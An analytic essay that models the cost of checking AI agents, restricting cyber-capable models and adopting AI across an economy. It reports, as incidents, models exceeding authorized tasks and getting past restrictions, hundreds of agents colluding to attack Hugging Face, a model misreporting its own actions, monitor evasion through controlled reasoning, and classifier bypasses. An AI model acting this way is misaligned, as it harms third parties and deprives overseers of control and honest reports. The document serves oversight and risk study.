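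For deciding when to check an agent, there is a more basic difficulty. These tests measure failure to finish a task, which often costs no more than the wasted time. An agent that reports that it is stuck has failed without harming anybody, while one that finishes may have done harm on the way. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs. On a real job, some of them would have looked like successes. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post.)

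A longer horizon therefore doesn't guarantee a lower hazard of costly harm. An agent with a constant hazard and a 16-hour half-life fails at a rate of 0.043 per hour of human work. If one failure in 43 is costly, the hazard of costly harm is 0.001 per hour. Nobody has measured this hazard on anything like the scale of METR's tests, and it could rise even as the overall failure rate falls.

### Doubling the length of a run

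If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a run less than doubles the probability of harm, contrary to what Nagaraj and Lee write. Their claim could be true if the hazard rose during the run. With a Weibull curve with shape parameter κ, doubling the run multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^κ, and a small probability of harm grows by nearly the same factor. The factor is 1.5 for κ = 0.6, where the hazard falls over time, and 2.8 for κ = 1.5, where it rises. The probability could also more than double if an agent needed time before it could do harm, for instance to find its way around a computer system.

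Even with a constant hazard, however, doubling the time between reviews can more than double the expected loss. An error that begins at a random moment in a run of T hours has, on average, T/2 hours to do damage before the review at the end. When errors are rare, doubling the length of the run roughly doubles the chance of an error and also doubles the average time an error lasts, so the expected loss roughly quadruples per run and doubles per hour of work.

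### The best interval between checks

Suppose an agent works continuously and a person reviews its work every T hours, at a cost of k per review. Costly errors begin at a rate of h per hour of running, and each does m dollars of damage per hour until a review finds it. The operator's average cost per hour is

k/T + hmT/2.

Longer intervals save on reviews but let errors run. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −k/T² + hm/2, is zero, which gives

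T = √(2k/(hm)).

With a review cost of $50, a hazard of 0.001 per hour and harm of $10,000 per hour, the best interval between reviews is √10 hours, or about 3.2 hours.

| Interval | Reviews, per hour | Expected harm, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $50 | $5 | $55 |
| 3.2 hours | $16 | $16 | $32 |
| 8 hours | $6 | $40 | $46 |
| 24 hours | $2 | $120 | $122 |

At the best interval, the operator spends as much on reviews as it expects to lose through errors. If the agent earns less than $32 an hour after its other costs, the operator shouldn't run it at any interval.

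Because the interval depends on the square root of the hazard, moderate errors in the operator's estimate of the hazard add fairly little to the total cost. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by a factor of two, and the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. An error of a factor of 20 makes the cost 2.3 times the minimum, and confusing task failure with harm could easily produce an error of that size. An operator who put the task-failure rate of 0.043 into the formula would review the agent every 29 minutes and pay $106 an hour instead of $32.

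Whether the hazard rises or falls during a run matters less here than it did for the 99% horizon. Each time the run doubled in length, the best interval between checks would grow by only about 15% if the hazard of harm fell with κ = 0.6, and shrink by about 16% if it rose with κ = 1.5. An operator who knows roughly how high the hazard is can therefore schedule checks sensibly without knowing whether it is rising or falling.

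The quality of the checks matters more. If each review finds an existing error with probability q, the average time to discovery rises from T/2 to T(1/q − 1/2), because some errors survive one or more reviews. When reviewers catch half of the errors each time, the best interval between checks drops from 3.2 hours to 1.8, and the lowest possible cost rises from $32 an hour to $55. These figures are optimistic if reviewers keep overlooking the same kind of error, because checking more often won't help them find it.

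### Harm done at once

Some errors do all their damage immediately. If each one costs C, the average cost gains a term hC, which does not depend on T. With C at $500,000 and the same hazard, this adds $500 an hour whether checks happen every ten minutes or once a week.

Nagaraj and Lee's proof implies that the check on an irreversible action has to come before the action. A bank might let an agent prepare transfers but require a person to approve each one. If one transfer in 10,000 would lose $500,000 and the person reliably spots the bad ones, approval saves an average of $50 per transfer, so it is worth having if it costs less than that. If the potential loss were $5,000, approval would save only 50 cents. An operator can therefore reserve approval for the few actions that are both irreversible and large, and leave the rest to periodic review.

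### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. On July 20, the company reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model had then behaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed, and that OpenAI had paused access.

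In one case, OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to submit results to a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and after about an hour of trying, it got past the restriction that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up at that point.

On a measure like METR's, the earlier models had failed part of the task and the new one had completed it, even though the failure was harmless and completing the task involved a breach. Persistence makes a model more likely to finish a task, but also more likely to do something forbidden, because each new attempt is another chance to do so. A half-hour test would have missed this breach.

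The disclosure was also an immediate harm, though a mild one, and no schedule of reviews could have undone it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together produced something nobody would have approved. A reviewer who checks actions one at a time will miss such errors however often they check, as in the case where q is close to zero. OpenAI therefore added an automated monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. Automation also makes each check cheaper. At five cents a check instead of $50, the formula above gives an interval of six minutes and a total cost of $1 an hour, if the monitor catches everything. False alarms add to that cost. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately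 cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and it trained the new model to do better. This is more direct evidence than METR's curves of a hazard that grows with the length of a run, and it concerns following instructions rather than completing the task.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed case was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but several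 weeks of use by a small group is not much exposure.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 20, the day OpenAI published that account, it also found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack took place on July 11–13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The agents were in a test of their hacking skills, a different setting from the internal use that OpenAI had just made safer.

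The victim noticed the attack before the operator, who discovered it nine days after it began. The attack lasted three days, so a weekly review could have missed all of it, while a daily review that recognized the problem could have cut it short. Expected harm in the formula depends on the time to discovery.

METR's independent investigation, published on August 26, described how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main goal seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. As with the long-horizon model, the agents caused harm by pursuing the task too far.

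If each agent had decided independently, with a small chance of joining, 700 of the 1,200 almost certainly would not have taken part. Cruise's cars shared a fault, but one car's collision did not make another's more likely. These agents could also influence each other, so each one's hazard depended on what the others were doing.

Suppose each agent that goes wrong recruits R others on average. If R is below one, a single bad agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) bad agents, including itself, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above one, the behavior can spread through much of the fleet. On a shared board every agent can reach every other, so R grows with the number of copies. If a bad agent has a one in 1,000 chance of recruiting each agent it reaches, R is about 0.5 for 500 agents and 1.2 for 1,200. Enlarging the fleet can therefore turn a contained problem into a widespread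 one even if no individual copy gets worse. Splitting 1,200 agents into ten equal groups with no way to communicate with each other would reduce R to about 0.12. Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion has a similar threshold, and they add that cutting technical connections is not enough if agents can still persuade each other through messages.

OpenAI later used the incident to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, zero failures in 100 trials would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. In a fleet of 1,200, that rate would mean 36 agents, and one can be enough to start the others if R is above one.

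Contagion also shortens the best interval between checks. If errors in the earlier example still begin at 0.001 per hour, but the number of agents involved doubles every hour until somebody intervenes, the best interval falls modestly, from 3.2 hours to about two. The cost of checking too late rises much more. A review every eight hours costs $655 an hour on average, compared with $46 without contagion. One person would need almost 600 hours to read 70,000 messages at half a minute each, so most of the checking for a fleet of this size has to be automatic, with the power to stop all the agents at once.

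## Restricted release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without being told to. A model with the same skills can also break into systems for people who ask it to, including a few criminals. The developer therefore has to decide who may use the model, as well as how many people may use it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made several such decisions about models that can find unknown software flaws and write code to attack them (exploits).

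### Four decisions

| Model | Who got access | Duration | Main reason for the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations from April 7, about 150 more from June 2 | No general release planned | Safeguards too weak to prevent misuse |
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone from June 9, but nobody from June 12 to July 1 | 18 days until the government lifted its order | A reported way around the safeguards |
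| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organizations on September 3, then paying customers; only testers for the strongest cyber functions | No end date for the limit on cyber functions | Ability to attack well-protected systems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | Shelved in late September | Inaccurate reports of its own actions, and actions beyond its authority |

Anthropic's outside launch partners for Mythos Preview included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before similar models spread. It would not release models this capable to the public until it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the organizations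 added later first had to meet security requirements. OpenAI had already chosen to offer wider access. In April it was expanding its own program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, though only the top tier could use its specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days (Axios, *Trump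 administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reason. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic opposed the order, so it is not a neutral source. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

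OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of capability, in deciding how to release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies the model as its first to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak program as the first to get access, followed by paying customers and developers over the next days. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, with wider access for defenders to follow. The restriction has a commercial cost, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defense as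 a critical source of revenue.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but said on September 28 that it had shelved the release. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and it tended to exceed its authorized task without checking back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause and train for the correct behavior.

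*Path to Astra* distinguishes harm caused by malicious users from harm caused by a model that acts without authority. Vetting users reduces misuse but does little about a model that misleads honest users. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra only to trusted customers would therefore have done little about its faults, although experts might have noticed them sooner.

### Who has access, and how many

In the basic model, cutting exposure reduces the benefit and the expected loss in the same proportion. Choosing users by the risk they pose reduces the expected loss by a larger proportion than the benefit. Suppose an AI system has 10 million users, of whom 100 are attackers. Removing half of the users at random removes about half of the attackers and half of the benefit. A vetting process that turns away 90% of attackers and 5% of everyone else removes 90% of the misuse and about 5% of the benefit.

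Attackers can also get around a limit that only restricts how many accounts get access. If a developer gives a model to a random 1% of accounts, an attacker with 100 accounts has a 63% chance that at least one gets access. One attacker can then harm many people, because so many run the same software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake website for a bank. The harm from a failure depends on how widely people use the vulnerable software, and may have little to do with how many people use the model.

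Even when all users are vetted, the risk of a leak grows with the number of organizations given access, because any of them could let an attacker use its access. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month is 5% with 50 organizations and 18% with 200. Requiring security measures before granting access lowers each organization's chance of a leak, so a larger program with strict requirements may be no riskier than a smaller one with weak requirements.

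Safeguards restrict individual requests in a similar way. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. If a request is worth $1 and a successful attack would cost $10 million, it makes sense to block any request with more than a one in 10 million chance of leading to an attack. A request with a one in a million chance has an expected cost of $10, even though 999,999 out of a million such requests would do no harm. Much of the burden of this blocking falls on honest security workers, because their requests look most like an attacker's. Programs for verified professionals exist largely to relieve that burden.

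Safeguards alone are less effective against a persistent attacker. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra and a 99.5% chance from Sol. Cutting the attacker off after three attempts would lower the chance with Astra to 23%. OpenAI similarly makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk, and its classifiers can stop what the model does not refuse.

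By the autumn, Anthropic was mainly restricting who could use its strongest Claude models without safeguards, more than who could use them at all. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports scores on a test called CVE Rediscovery. Claude Opus 5.5, an ordinary commercial model, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, available only to vetted organizations, scored 78.3%. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and is also limited to vetted organizations, but the public can use the same underlying model, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2. On October 6 Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with different levels for different kinds of work.

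### What defenders gain from a head start

Once defenders fix a flaw, attackers cannot use it against updated systems, whichever model they have. Giving defenders early access to a model can therefore make all later releases less dangerous, including those of other companies.

The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the project's first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

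Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. In more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that rating for 62%, which implies about 3,900 serious flaws in total. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws by May 22, and the maintainers had patched 75. Even if all 75 patches came after the April 7 launch, that is about 50 a month. At that rate, patching 3,900 flaws would take more than six years. Anthropic expected many more patches soon and thought it had missed some existing ones, so the true rate is probably higher. Still, some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

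Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. Customers of Anthropic's security product used Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws of all kinds in three weeks. The comparison is rough because these flaws may have been easier to fix, but it suggests that a head start helps more when an organization has paid staff and controls its own code. Volunteer projects may benefit more from money and help with patches than from extra months of exclusive access. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using its model.

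Patches protect only the users who install them. The value of defenders' head start therefore depends on how many users install patches before attackers get a similar model, and installation can lag far behind the discovery of flaws.

### What restriction buys

Restricting a model prevents harm only until attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. Suppose that would take L months and the restriction lasts M months. Let D be the harm avoided per month before then and B the benefit forgone per month by users without access. The value of the restriction is

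D × (the smaller of M and L) − B × M.

If D is larger than B, each month of restriction up to L adds D − B, and each month after L costs B, so the best restriction lasts L months. If D is smaller than B, the developer should not restrict the model. The table shows the value of a restriction when D is $50 million a month and B is $20 million a month.

| Length of restriction | Others match it after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
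|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| 6 months | $30 million | $180 million | $180 million |
| 12 months | −$90 million | $60 million | $360 million |

The developer does not need to know L in advance if it can tell when others catch up. It can keep the restriction while D exceeds B and lift it when the same capability becomes available elsewhere.

Competitors can catch up quickly. In May, Mythos Preview was the strongest model on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. By September 1, less than five months after Mythos Preview launched, Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that Astra had already been exposed to some of the test material, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better than Sol on that test too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

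But the period L does not end when a competitor builds an equally capable model if the competitor also restricts it. An attacker needs a version without effective safeguards, such as a stolen copy, a poorly protected service or an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. L therefore lasts until the first such version of equal skill appears. This can take longer than the lag between leading companies, and the least cautious developer able to build a model of that skill may determine when L ends.

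The lag also differs by task. Anthropic found that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration from the Amazon report. These included the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models. For that task L had already passed, so withholding Fable prevented almost no harm. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating bypasses takes account of this. Its criteria are how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, and how easily people can find it and turn it into an attack.

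The government may still have had a reason for a brief suspension, because at first nobody knows whether a bypass that works in one narrow case also works more widely. Suspension is worthwhile if the probability of a serious bypass, times the harm it would do per month, exceeds the benefit forgone per month. If a serious bypass would do 20 times as much harm as the model does good, suspension is worthwhile when the probability is above 5%. But that probability should change quickly as people test the bypass. Anthropic said on the day of the order that other public models had the same capability, and independent testers could have checked this. Unless they found something worse, the case for keeping Fable offline would have weakened well before 18 days had passed.

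Anthropic argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would halt all new releases by leading developers, since no known safeguard stops every bypass. This is a good objection to permanent withdrawal but a weaker one to a pause of a few days. But a pause does some harm to security. The order also cut off Mythos 5, which trusted partners were using for defense, and the government did not approve its return for a set of US organizations until June 26.

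Giving defenders early access can make a restriction more valuable by reducing harm after L has passed. If patches made during the restriction cut the later harm of $50 million a month by 10%, they save $5 million a month, or $120 million over two years. A restriction that also denied defenders the model would lose this gain. In the table's example, if others caught up after three months, early access for defenders would be worth more than the restriction itself.

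### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch Fable off on the day of the order and bring it back with a new classifier. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, because people who have downloaded the parameters can keep running them and can use further training to remove the model's tendency to refuse.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of enabling attacks that do $50 million of harm a month, and nobody can tell before release whether it will. If the developer runs it as a service and withdraws it two weeks after the harm starts, the expected loss is $2.5 million. If the developer instead publishes the weights, which it can't recall, and attackers use them for two years, the expected loss is $120 million. The loss is 48 times as large because the harm lasts 48 times as long. In models of technology adoption, being unable to reverse a decision is also a reason to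 wait.

The calculation assumes that attackers would otherwise have had nothing similar for two years. If an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared after three months anyway, only the first three months of harm count, and the expected loss falls to $15 million. A developer well behind the leaders may therefore add little danger by publishing weights. The first developer to publish at a new level adds the most danger and also makes every other company's restrictions on the same capability useless.

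Open weights have security benefits too. Maintainers can scan private code without sending it to another company, and defenders who wouldn't qualify for a vetted program can still use the model. They also can't lose access without warning, as users of Mythos 5 did. These benefits are a reason to publish weights once restriction no longer keeps the capability from attackers. Until then, it is harder to argue that they justify the risk.

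### Pricing the harm or capping the risk

So far this comparison has put both harm and benefit in dollars. A risk cap instead limits the probability of a failure to some maximum e. By the basic model's formula for the chance of at least one failure, a constant hazard h then allows exposure of

−ln(1 − e)/h.

With a cap of 1% and a hazard of one in 10 million per session, the limit is about 100,000 sessions. A service with a million sessions a day would reach it in less than two and a half hours. The next table compares the cap with pricing the harm, assuming each session brings a benefit of $2.

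| Cost of a failure | Expected loss per session | Best scale if the operator prices the harm | Sessions under a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.10 | No limit | 100,000 |
| $10 million | $1 | No limit | 100,000 |
| $1 billion | $100 | No deployment | 100,000 |

Under the price test, an operator deploys fully if a failure costs less than $20 million and not at all if it costs more. An operator who is unsure whether a severe cyberattack would cost $10 million or $1 billion therefore cannot use the test to choose a scale. The cap allows the same scale at all three costs. This protects the operator from errors in the cost estimate, but the cap can be far too strict if the cost is low or far too lax if it is high.

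Some harms have no agreed price. Abbas and colleagues argue that adding a severity score to a sum of money gives a number with no meaningful unit, so they compare net value only among systems that meet their caps on severe harms. But those caps apply to each request and do not limit the total risk across all requests.

A cap can also prevent an operator from adjusting its estimates to justify a release it already wants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that in standard risk management, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyzes the risks. Setting the criteria first matters when the operator receives the revenue from a release and strangers suffer most of the harm.

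The main objection to caps on harm is that they ignore benefits. Suppose each session with a security model adds one in 10 million to the chance of a severe attack, but helps defenders remove two in 10 million. Each session makes a severe attack less likely overall, but a 1% cap that counts only the added risk would still stop the model's use after 100,000 sessions. The standards that Ziosi and colleagues discuss also differ on whether risk includes benefits. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including possible gains, while safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm.

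Defenders of caps can reply that the cap should apply to the total chance of an attack, after accounting for attacks that the model helps to prevent. This solves the problem in the example, but it requires an estimate of the harm avoided, which is hard to check and easy for a company with a stake in the result to exaggerate. Defenders can also reply that society can consider benefits when it sets the cap, and allow a higher risk for more valuable uses. Tiered access can do this by giving hospital security teams functions that the general public does not get.

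A cap can also show how much its author implicitly thinks a failure would cost. Refusing a session worth $2 because of a one in 10 million chance of failure makes sense only if a failure costs more than $20 million. If the regulator thinks a failure would cost far less, the cap is too strict, and if they think it would cost far more, even the first 100,000 sessions may not be worth the risk. This check works best when the regulator can put at least a rough price on a failure. Otherwise, the cap is a judgment about what people should have to accept, and no calculation of net benefit can replace it.

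Caps on use still depend on an accurate hazard estimate. If the true hazard is ten times the estimate, the cap should be a tenth as large. A cautious operator can base the cap on an upper bound for the hazard. If the only evidence is n trials without a failure, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/n per use. Keeping the total risk of failure to 1% then allows about n/300 further uses, so three million trials without a failure would justify only 10,000 more uses.

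Such an allowance is too small for almost any commercial service, so operators need evidence about why failures are unlikely as well as a clean record. Under Bishop and colleagues' method for driverless cars, an assessor who began 95% confident that the system had no dangerous flaw could allow about 0.7n further uses at the same 1% cap, more than 200 times as many. For a cyber model, that initial confidence would also have to cover attackers who change their methods, because a clean record against past attackers is weak evidence about how the model will fare against new ones.

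### Safety cases for a limited period

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. If it also includes a deployment window, such as the next three months, it can set a cap on the chance of a severe failure during that window. The operator then has to show that the cumulative hazard over the window stays below the cap.

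OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and Anthropic argued that Fable's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already in use. Neither company's published account gives a probability of harm or the period it would cover, so a reader cannot tell whether the conclusion would still hold with ten times as many users or after a year. Anthropic's comparison has a further weakness, because risks that are acceptable for each release can add up over several releases.

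Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious requests a month to a hypothetical model like Astra. The model refuses 91.5% of them, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests, and other safeguards stop 99% of the rest. If one in 100 of the answers that get through leads to a severe attack, the hazard is 0.0085 a month. The table shows how long the model could run under a 1% cap with these assumptions and a few variations.

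| Assumption | Hazard per month | Longest window under a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.0085 | 36 days |
| The model refuses only 59% of requests, as Sol did | 0.041 | 7 days |
| As above, plus a 2% chance a month of a bypass that defeats every safeguard and lasts a month | 0.0285 | 11 days |
| The same bypass, but the operator closes it within a day | 0.014 | 22 days |

The original calculation multiplies the safeguards' failure rates, which is valid only if they fail independently. A *universal jailbreak*, a method that defeats protections against a wide range of harmful requests, can make several safeguards fail at once (a common-cause failure). In the example, even a small chance of one contributes more than twice as much hazard as all the ordinary failures combined. Fixing the jailbreak quickly recovers much of the lost time. Testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable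 by June 30, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, and it was creating a team to watch for reports of bypasses at all hours. OpenAI has a similar program.

The evidence for a safeguard can also weaken from one model to the next. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls that reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But Astra behaved better than Sol in most other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. A safety case for Astra could therefore rely more on the model's good behavior and less on the monitors than a safety case for Sol.

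At the end of a window, the operator can lower the hazard, make a new case or stop. If it renews the same 1% allowance every month and the hazard stays at that limit, the chance of a severe failure over five years is 45%. Limiting lifetime risk would require a smaller allowance for each window, or a hazard that falls fast enough as safeguards and patches improve.

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, so a safety case would have to cover all later use. If the monthly hazard stayed constant, a severe attack would eventually be almost certain. The cumulative hazard stays limited only if the monthly hazard falls, for instance because owners patch their software and attackers move on to newer models. If the hazard starts at 0.0085 a month and declines exponentially with an average life of 12 months, it adds up to 0.102, or about a 10% chance of a severe attack. Meeting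 a 1% cap would require a starting hazard about a tenth as large, which the developer would have to achieve without classifiers or monitoring.

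## Adopting AI across an economy: the case for waiting to learn

Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, and an economy's switch to a new technology can be too, because people reorganize their work around it. Once secondary schools have built their teaching around chatbots, they may be unable to drop them even if students turn out to learn less. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use this example to motivate a model of how fast an economy should adopt AI. They ask how many sectors should use the technology at each date, as society gradually learns whether it is dangerous.

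### Sectors, a possible disaster and a chance of no return

Each of many sectors uses either an old technology of quality Q_O or a new one of quality Q_N. The quality of the old technology grows at rate g_O a year, and that of the new one grows faster, at rate g_N. A sector produces Q_O with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one.

The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation, cyberattacks or mass unemployment. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a disaster. If a disaster is going to happen, it arrives at a constant rate λ per year. From then on, sector i suffers damage of δ_i·Q_N a year for as long as it uses the new technology. Damage grows with the technology's quality, Q_N, because a more capable AI does more harm in the wrong hands, for example by writing more convincing disinformation.

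When the disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology has probability η of being unable to switch back to the old one, in which case it suffers the damage forever. In the main version of the model, damage is at least as large as the new technology's output (δ_i ≥ α), so every sector that can switch back does, and escapes further harm. A planner chooses which sectors adopt, and when, to maximize expected output minus damage, discounted at rate ρ.

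### How the belief in a disaster falls

Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. Over a short time dt, a dangerous technology avoids a disaster with probability 1 − λdt, while a safe one always does. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of danger, μ/(1 − μ), by 1 − λdt. After t quiet years, the odds have shrunk by a factor of exp(−λt), which is the same as saying that the belief changes at the rate

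dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their calibration, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%. This is the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, about 10%, doubled to allow for lesser misuses. They set λ at 5% a year, so if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The odds that one is coming start at one to four and halve every 14 years if none occurs. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is 8.4%, and after 40 it is 3.3%.

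The planner faces a hazard of μλ, which falls from 1% a year at the start to 0.42% after 20 years and 0.16% after 40. It falls even though the technology itself has not become safer, because a clean record makes it more likely that the technology was safe all along, as in the basic model's example of an uncertain hazard.

### When a sector should adopt

Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

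αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ_i − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλ is the current chance per year of a disaster, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the cost of being stuck. Its first term is the present value of the output the old technology would have produced from then on. Its second term is the present value of the damage in excess of what the new technology produces. The condition is the basic model's comparison of b with hC, except that the hazard and the cost change over time.

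Suppose a sector would produce $100 a year with the old technology and faces damage of twice its output with the new technology. The calibration sets α to 1, η to 50%, ρ to 4% and g_O to 2%, and the two technologies start out equally good. With g_N at 2.6%, the new technology is 12.7% better after 20 years. Being stuck would cost the sector $5,000 in lost output and $8,054 in net damage. The chance of that is 0.21% a year, so the expected loss is $27.49 a year. That exceeds the annual gain of $12.75, so the sector should wait. Ten years later, per $100 of old output, the gain has risen to $19.72 and the expected loss has fallen to $17.90, so the sector should adopt.

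If η were zero, every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive, however likely a disaster was, because the sector could abandon it if a disaster came. Irreversibility is therefore the only reason for delay in this model. The condition has no term for the value of information because society learns at the same speed whatever the sector does. The sector waits only because this year's expected loss exceeds this year's gain.

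### Slow at first, then fast

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damages vary by sector and are uniformly distributed between one and five times the new technology's output. They consider two growth rates for the technology. The shares in the table are calculated from their formula and parameters, assuming no disaster has occurred.

| Year | Belief in a disaster | Sectors adopting, g_N = 2.6% | Sectors adopting, g_N = 3.8% |
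|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

At 2.6% growth, no sector should adopt for the first 18 years, and all of them should have adopted by year 43. The start is slow partly because the new technology begins no better than the old one, so there is nothing to gain from adopting it at first. Caution also delays adoption, since the new technology would have to start out 25% more productive for even the least risky sector to adopt at once.

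To see why adoption speeds up, we can solve the condition for the highest damage L at which a sector should adopt:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − Q_O/Q_N)/(μλη) − (Q_O/Q_N)/(ρ − g_O)].

The belief μ is in the denominator, so halving μ doubles the largest term. A fall from 4% to 2% opens many more sectors to adoption than a fall from 20% to 18%, though both are two percentage points. L rises further as the new technology's advantage grows.

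This acceleration depends on how the sectors differ. In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also consider sectors with equal damages that differ in how much they gain from the new technology. In this case, learning tends to make adoption fast at first and slower later. Suppose both technologies improve at 2% a year, damage is twice the old technology's output, and the other parameters stay the same. A sector should then adopt at the start if the new technology would make it at least 40% more productive. This threshold falls to 19% after 20 years and 8% after 40, so it drops about twice as much in the first 20 years as in the next 20.

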